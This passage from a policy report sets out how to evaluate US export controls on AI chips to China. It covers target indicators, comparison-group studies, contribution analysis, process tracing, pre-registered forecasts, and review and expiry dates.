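The aim could read: "By 31 December 2028, developers headquartered in China will take at least 12 months to match each new level that American models reach on a fixed set of long software and cyber tasks." The baseline is the average lag since 2023, which Epoch AI puts at seven months. Epoch used a broad index, so the evaluator would have to measure the lag again on the chosen tasks. Officials worried about one particular ability, such as finding flaws in software, would instead set a date before which no Chinese model should have it.

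This aim implies a target for the Chinese developer's compute as a share of its American rival's. Under the simple delay model used earlier, if American effective compute grows fourfold a year, a seven-month delay corresponds to a 45 percent share and a 12-month delay to 25 percent. If officials expected the rule to cut the share only to 40 percent, the delay would be about eight months, and they would need to change either the rule or the aim.

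| Link | Assumption | Indicator and source | Baseline | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smugglers bring in fewer chips | BIS can find the resellers that divert them | Chips smuggled into China a year, from random return requests and inspections | 140,000 (CNAS's median estimate for 2024) | 50,000 in 2027 |
| Chinese companies rent less compute abroad | Cloud providers know who their customers are | H100-equivalents rented, from licence applications and audits | 900,000 | 300,000 by the end of 2027 |
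| Chinese chipmakers do not fill the gap | Shortages of memory and tools limit output | H100-equivalents made a year, from intelligence estimates | 500,000 in 2026 | At most 100,000 above the no-rule forecast for 2028 |
| The best-equipped Chinese developer has less compute | Beijing does not pool chips for one developer | Its training compute as a share of the leading American developer's | 45 percent | 25 percent by mid-2028 |
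| Its models arrive later | Model quality depends mainly on compute | Months behind on the fixed tasks, from the evaluator's tests | 7 | 12 by the end of 2028 |

Much of the data for this table is secret or missing. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers only 10 to 20 percent of China's AI computing performance, and American controls may have made Chinese owners more secretive. If coverage rose from 10 to 20 percent between two counts, China's compute would appear to double even if it had added no chips.

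The US government has better records of exports than of production in Chinese factories. Exporters file shipment details electronically, and BIS, the Census Bureau and customs officers can read the filings, but the public cannot. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a platform that would give accredited auditors access. BIS also requires data centres that it has approved in advance to keep inventory logs and report twice a year, and it could extend those requirements to every large buyer. For Chinese factories, officials would have to rely on intelligence estimates. If those estimates could be wrong by 30 percent, officials could not use them to tell whether a target of a 10 percent change had been met.

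An indicator can also measure the wrong thing. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* reports that American companies had 96 percent of the world's AI compute capacity in late 2025 (Nvidia 67 percent, Google 18 and Amazon 11). Nvidia designs chips and sells most of them, so the figure appears to count chips by designer. An Nvidia chip in a Beijing data centre would then add to the American share, which makes the figure a reasonable baseline for the market-share goal but a misleading one for the slowdown goal.

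Publishing targets also gives a rival something to manipulate, as Goodhart's law predicts. Harithas, writing for CSIS, suggests that China's target of 300 exaflops for its national computing network may be a feint, and that China will try to keep American attention on weak, visible figures. Officials can make this harder by choosing indicators that are difficult to fake, such as the quality of released models, since a Chinese company that holds back its best model to look slow loses customers. They can also publish the type of test but keep the tasks secret, and compare indicators from different links in the causal chain. If chip arrivals fall by two thirds while Chinese models improve faster than forecast, the evaluator has a reason to look for a hidden cluster.

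Four parts remain:

- **Counterfactual.** Before the rule starts, forecasters estimate that without it the Chinese developer's share of compute would rise to 50 percent and the delay would shrink to six months, with a likely range of four to nine. The rule should therefore add about six months.
- **Cost limit.** American chip companies should lose no more than $20 billion a year in sales compared with the forecast. For scale, Long (2025), in *Decoupling Risks*, estimated for the think tank ITIF that a complete break with China would cost American companies about $77 billion in semiconductor sales in the first year. If losses exceed the limit, BIS must reconsider the thresholds even if the delay is on target.
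- **Failure.** The rule fails if the delay at the end of 2028 is below nine months, because a rule with no effect could produce the same result. The limits then lapse. A delay of nine to 12 months allows one extension of a year. Without that cap on extensions, supporters could keep asking for more time.
- **Evaluator.** GAO does the evaluation, with access to licence records. UK government guidance recommends recording an evaluation's intent, design and methods before it begins, and suggests that independent evaluators or outside reviewers can make the findings more credible.

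### Short statements for the other two goals

| Part | Military-denial goal | Market-share goal |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | By the end of 2028, Chinese weapons projects that need advanced chips take at least 12 months longer than they otherwise would | In 2028, American companies receive at least 30 percent of Chinese spending on data-centre accelerators |
| Links | Weapons institutes cannot buy, smuggle or rent the chips; Chinese chips are not good enough; the projects really depend on them | Both governments allow sales; buyers choose American chips in place of Chinese ones; developers keep using CUDA |
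| Main indicator | Months from first request to regular use, from intelligence; baseline 24, target 36 | Share of spending, from market research; baseline 34 percent (Nvidia, first half of 2026), target 30 percent |
| Counterfactual | Similar projects that run on older chips | Forecast share if BIS refused every licence: 10 percent |
| Cost limit | $5 billion a year in lost civilian sales | 100,000 H100-equivalents a year of extra Chinese compute, net of the Chinese chips that the sales displace |
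| Failure and decision | Delay under six months: BIS replaces the nationwide ban with checks on buyers | Share under 20 percent after a year of open licensing: BIS returns to a presumption of denial |
| Evaluator | GAO staff with security clearances | Outside economists with access to licence records |

The market-share target is below the baseline because forecasters expect the American share to fall in any case, so holding 30 percent would be a success. A forecast helps only if the forecaster states which policy it assumes. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites a projection by the research firm TrendForce that Chinese companies would reach 50 percent of their home AI chip market in 2026. To use that number as a counterfactual, an evaluator would need to know whether TrendForce expected H200s to be on sale.

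Writing the links down would also give critics something specific to test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* concludes that H200 sales ease China's compute shortage but do not appear to alter its push to use its own chips. That conclusion would address the second market-share link in the statement above, and an evaluator could check it against companies' orders.

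### What a broken link shows

If the delay is still seven months at the end of 2028, the slowdown rule has failed, but officials cannot tell why from that number alone. The World Bank distinguishes implementation failure, in which a programme does not deliver its outputs, from theory failure, in which it delivers them but they make no difference. Officials can tell which occurred by checking the earlier links in the table.

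| Smuggled chips and rented compute | Developer's compute | Models | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still arriving | Not reduced | Not delayed | Weak enforcement; the theory remains untested |
| Cut | Not reduced | Not delayed | Chinese chips or pooling replaced what was lost |
| Cut | Reduced | Not delayed | Wrong theory: compute was not the main limit |
| Still arriving | Not reduced | Delayed | The rule worked no better than in the first row; something else delayed the models |
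| Cut | Reduced | Delayed | None visible, but the evaluator still has to show that the rule was the cause |

If chips are still arriving, BIS needs more inspectors or better records, and has no reason yet to give up the aim. If the developer's compute has fallen to 25 percent of the American leader's but its models are no further behind than before, hiring more inspectors would waste money. In the simple model, a seven-month delay requires an effective share of 45 percent, so a developer with 25 percent of the hardware would have to be using it about 1.8 times as efficiently as its American rival, or making up the difference by distillation. Officials should first rule out a hidden cluster, because unreported compute would produce the same readings. If there is none, they should stop relying on chip limits to slow models, whichever explanation is right.

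Chips can also arrive legally, as the A800 and H800 did. In that case the thresholds are at fault, and stricter enforcement of the same rules would not stop the shipments.

### Comparing affected and unaffected groups

Evaluators cannot compare China with an otherwise identical country that faces no controls, but they can often compare products or companies that a rule affects with others that it does not. The standard method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the unaffected group from the change in the affected group, as in the job-training example. Suppose the time between major models rises from six months to 11 after the rule for Chinese developers that rented American chips abroad, and from six months to eight for developers that own their chips. The estimated effect of the rule is 5 − 2 = 3 extra months between models.

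The method assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule. An evaluator can partly check this by seeing whether they changed by similar amounts in earlier years. The method also assumes that the rule does not affect the comparison group, which is doubtful here. Developers who lose rented chips may buy computing time from developers who own chips, which would slow both groups and make the estimate of the rule's effect too small.

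*Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a study for the European Commission's research centre, examines four waves of American controls between 2020 and 2023. It uses monthly exports of 32 product categories from January 2017 to August 2024 to compare controlled products going to China with products and destinations that the controls did not affect. In its estimates, American chip exports to China fell by 21 percent, while exports of chipmaking equipment from other producing countries rose by 66.2 percent, or about $11.45 billion a year. The European Union's equipment exports rose by 139 percent and Japan's by 65 percent.

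The researchers conclude that the fall in chip exports achieved the objective of the controls. That fall is only an early link in the slowdown chain, and the rise in equipment exports strengthens the Chinese factories on which the third link depends. The 21 percent figure probably understates the effect on advanced chips, because the categories also include older chips that the controls don't cover. Chinese factories may have stockpiled some of the extra equipment because they expected the Dutch and Japanese restrictions of 2023.

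*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, measured the costs to American suppliers when BIS put their Chinese customers on its restricted lists. It compared these suppliers with other exporters to China in the same industry and size group. In the three years after a listing, the suppliers ended 50 to 75 percent more relationships even with Chinese customers that BIS had not listed, and formed 60 to 68 percent fewer new ones. They did not find replacement customers in the United States or allied countries. Their revenue, profitability and employment fell, but their investment did not fall significantly.

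Suppliers' share prices fell 2.5 percent more than the market would predict, an average loss of $857 million per supplier and $130 billion in total. The total is a one-time fall in value that reflects what investors expected in all later years, so an official could not compare it with a limit of $20 billion in lost sales a year. The share-price data cover 250 listings from 2010 to 2022, so they provide little evidence about the chip thresholds themselves, which apply to products and took effect only in the last months of that period. Whether such losses reduce American innovation is a separate question. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* found no impact from the recent semiconductor controls and calls the debate "largely anecdotal".

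*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) used company accounts from 2012 to 2024 and found that listing a Chinese company cut its revenue by 58 percent, its employment by 33 percent and its assets by 36 percent. Listing did not significantly affect solvency, so the companies shrank but mostly survived. The study could not observe whether listed companies moved business into new, unlisted ones. If many did, part of the 58 percent is business that continued under other names. BIS also does not choose companies at random, and companies already under scrutiny might have lost business anyway.

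Studies of Chinese innovation have found conflicting results on patents and research spending. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied a 2007 rule on goods with military uses. Three other papers examined companies on the Entity List: the World Bank working paper *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024), *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025), and *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China*.

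| Study | Comparison | Years | Result for affected companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Importers of controlled goods, with importers of goods that BIS dropped from its draft | 2001–2013 | Research spending up 49.1 percent, patent applications up 41.3 percent |
| Cao and colleagues | Listed companies, with similar unlisted ones | 2006–2021 | Patent applications down 9.9 percent, or 14.0 percent after adjusting for quality |
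| Hayakawa and Yang | Listed companies, with similar unlisted ones | 2015–2022 | No increase in research spending |
| *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* | Companies on Chinese stock exchanges, before and after listing | 2017–2022 | Patent applications and research spending up |

The studies probably conflict partly because they cover different types of control. A company on the Entity List loses access to many American goods at once and often loses its American research partners too. Cao and colleagues found that the whole decline in patents came from companies that had previously worked with American inventors. The 2007 rule restricted particular products, as the chip thresholds do, which makes it the closer precedent for AI chips. The type of control doesn't explain the whole conflict, because the last study in the table also covers the Entity List and found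 the opposite of the World Bank result. Patents are also a weak indicator, because a company may file more of them when it has to redesign its products without American parts, even if the new products are worse.

The 2007 study has the strongest comparison group. BIS drafted a list of 77 product categories, then removed 18 after reviewing their military relevance, the volume of American exports and the availability of foreign alternatives. Companies that had imported the 18 became the control group. BIS dropped the 18 partly because they mattered less to the military, so they were not a random choice, but they are much closer to the controlled goods than a typical import. Importers of controlled goods cut their purchases of those goods from all countries by 55.4 percent, so other foreign suppliers did not make up the loss. Meanwhile, patent applications related to those goods more than quadrupled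 among the importers' Chinese suppliers. Huawei and SMIC are the equivalent suppliers in AI, and a similar response from them would weaken the third link of the slowdown chain.

BIS could create such comparisons deliberately. It could keep a dated record of the products, countries and companies it considered controlling but did not. Since it lacks the staff to inspect all resellers at once anyway, it could also choose at random which to inspect first, then compare diversion between those and the ones inspected later.

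Two studies from 2026 have weaker designs. *Hardware Restrictions and AI Competition*, presented at a conference in April, reports that successive restrictions on Nvidia chips were followed by gains on AI benchmarks. Models improved almost everywhere in those years, so this sequence is not evidence that the restrictions caused the gains or failed to slow them. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* makes a better comparison, tracking how often programmers copied language-model projects on GitHub, relative to other projects, week by week around four American policy dates. But two of the dates, 9 August and 7 October 2022, are only about eight weeks apart, and OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks after the second. Any long window around the October date would therefore also pick up the worldwide surge of interest in language models.

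A narrow purpose statement can also miss some effects of the controls. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) found that American applications for patents in China fell by 12 to 40 percent in the technology fields that Washington restricted, relative to other fields. Officials who care about American companies' position in China would want the purpose statement to set a limit on such declines.

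### Tracing the cause in a single case

Only a handful of Chinese companies train frontier models, too few for most statistical methods. John Mayne, a former official in Canada's audit office, developed contribution analysis for programmes that nobody can run as an experiment. ILAC's *Contribution Analysis*, his 2008 guide, lists four kinds of evidence for concluding that a programme contributed to a result:

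- the theory of change is plausible, and at least some of the key people agree with it;
- the programme did what it planned to do;
- the expected chain of results occurred;
- the evaluator has examined other influences and either dismissed them or acknowledged their share.

The method does not always require evidence for every link. Mayne accepts proof of delivery alone where earlier research has established the remaining links. For example, health officials who confirm that children received a vaccine can assume immunity because previous programmes have shown it. Nobody has similarly shown that refusing a chip export delays an AI model, so counting refusals is not enough and the evaluator has to collect evidence for every link.

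If all five slowdown targets were met and other explanations looked weak, an evaluator could reasonably call the rule a "contributory cause". The *Contribution analysis briefing* from TASO, a British research body for higher education, quotes this term from a 2014 paper by Befani and Mayne. The finding would be enough to rebut the claim that the rule did nothing. But the evaluator still could not say whether the rule had added six months of delay or two, and so could not weigh its benefit against $20 billion of lost sales.

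Process tracing examines one case in more detail. BetterEvaluation's *Process Tracing* describes four tests, which differ in how much a pass or a failure proves. These tests could be applied, for example, to the claim that the remote access rule delayed Moonshot AI's next major model.

| Test | Evidence in the Moonshot case | If it passes | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | The model is late | Slight support | Slight doubt |
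| Hoop | Moonshot lost rented chips before the model was due | The claim survives | The claim is ruled out |
| Smoking gun | A planning document records a cancelled training run and names the lost chips as the reason | Strong support | Some doubt |
| Doubly decisive | One piece of evidence that confirms the claim and excludes every other cause | Settled | Ruled out |

BetterEvaluation notes that evidence for the fourth test is rare. The second is the most practical for American officials because cloud providers outside China have the records needed to apply it. If those records show that Moonshot kept all its chips until after the planned release date, the rule did not delay the model by depriving Moonshot of compute.

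The weight of missing evidence depends on how likely the search was to find it. TASO's *Process tracing briefing* uses the example of feeling for change in a pocket, where finding nothing is strong evidence that there is none. A complete set of provider records supports the same inference, but the Chinese military's public notices don't, because the buyers choose what to publish. Process tracing also can't show the size of an effect beyond the case studied. If the rule delayed Moonshot by four months, other developers may have lost a year or nothing.

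### Forecasts recorded before a rule takes effect

A forecast can serve as the counterfactual when there is no comparison group. GAO had to estimate Russia's lost growth after the event, using other countries' data. BIS could instead ask each forecaster on a panel, before a rule starts, to forecast the delay in Chinese models with the rule and without it. The panel should include people who oppose the rule.

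The forecasts are more useful if they include the quantities behind them. In the worked example, the no-rule delay of six months follows from a compute share of 50 percent and fourfold yearly growth in American compute. If American growth turns out to be only threefold, the same share gives a delay of about 7.6 months. With an observed delay of 12 months, the rule's apparent effect is then 4.4 months, not six. Forecasters who had written down only "six months" would have credited the rule with the extra 1.6 months.

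The main weakness of judging a rule against a panel's forecast is that people forecast AI badly, and a range of two to 20 months would fit nearly any result. An evaluator can check the panel's skill on something the rule barely affects, such as the growth of American data centres. If the panel was off by half there, its forecast for China should be given little weight. Forecasts also cannot show why a result occurred, so they work best alongside evidence on each link between the rule and the result.

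### Classified annexes, review dates and expiry

Secrecy limits what officials can publish, but it does not prevent evaluation. The UK government asks that evaluations be "as open as possible and as closed as necessary". The Ministry of Defence's *Evaluation Strategy to 2030* (2026) applies this guidance to sensitive programmes and calls for publication where security allows. The ministry treats each assumption in a theory of change as a risk, which staff must monitor and act on if the assumption weakens. It has approved at least 125 project evaluation plans and completed more than 20 evaluation reports, which shows that a defence ministry can evaluate its projects and that plans are easier to produce than results.

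For a chip control, BIS could publish the aim, the list of links, the review dates and the failure condition. A classified annex would contain the intelligence baselines, the sources and the exact test tasks. Congressional committees and GAO should receive the annex before the rule takes effect, so that nobody can alter a baseline later. At each review, the public would learn whether each link had met its target, even if the number stayed secret.

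Setting review dates addresses the complaint that controls take years to work while AI changes within months. The early effects of controls appear much sooner than the last one. Investors reacted to listings within days, and Bonnet and colleagues found that the effect on equipment exports became clear after about eight months. Cao and colleagues found that the decline in high-technology patents grew two years after listing. The slowdown rule could therefore be reviewed after 12 months for smuggling and rental, after 18 months for chip production and the developer's compute, and finally after 24 months for models.

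A target that compares Chinese models with the American frontier stays meaningful as both improve, unlike a fixed score. But the test tasks will go out of date once the best models can do nearly all of them. The evaluator should then run the old and new tasks side by side for one review, so that a change of test is not mistaken for a change in the gap. When BIS changes the rule, as it has at least once a year since 2022, staff should keep collecting the same indicators.

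Unlike a review, an expiry date forces BIS to decide whether to keep a rule. If the final measurement is due on 31 December 2028, the rule could lapse on 31 March 2029 unless BIS renews it and publishes the evaluator's findings. A date alone achieves little, as the unexplained extension of the Affiliates Rule suspension shows. One drawback of an expiry date is that Chinese companies may wait for it instead of paying smugglers or switching to Huawei. That would serve both the slowdown and market-share goals until the date arrives, but a rush of orders would follow. Beijing may also try to bargain over renewal.

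Expiry also changes the incentives of the officials who control the data. An official who wants the rule gone could let it lapse by not supplying the figures. If the rule had no expiry date, an official who wants to keep it could withhold them to avoid a bad verdict. Congress would therefore have to give the evaluator a legal right to the licence records, export filings and inspection results, and set a deadline for BIS to hand them over.
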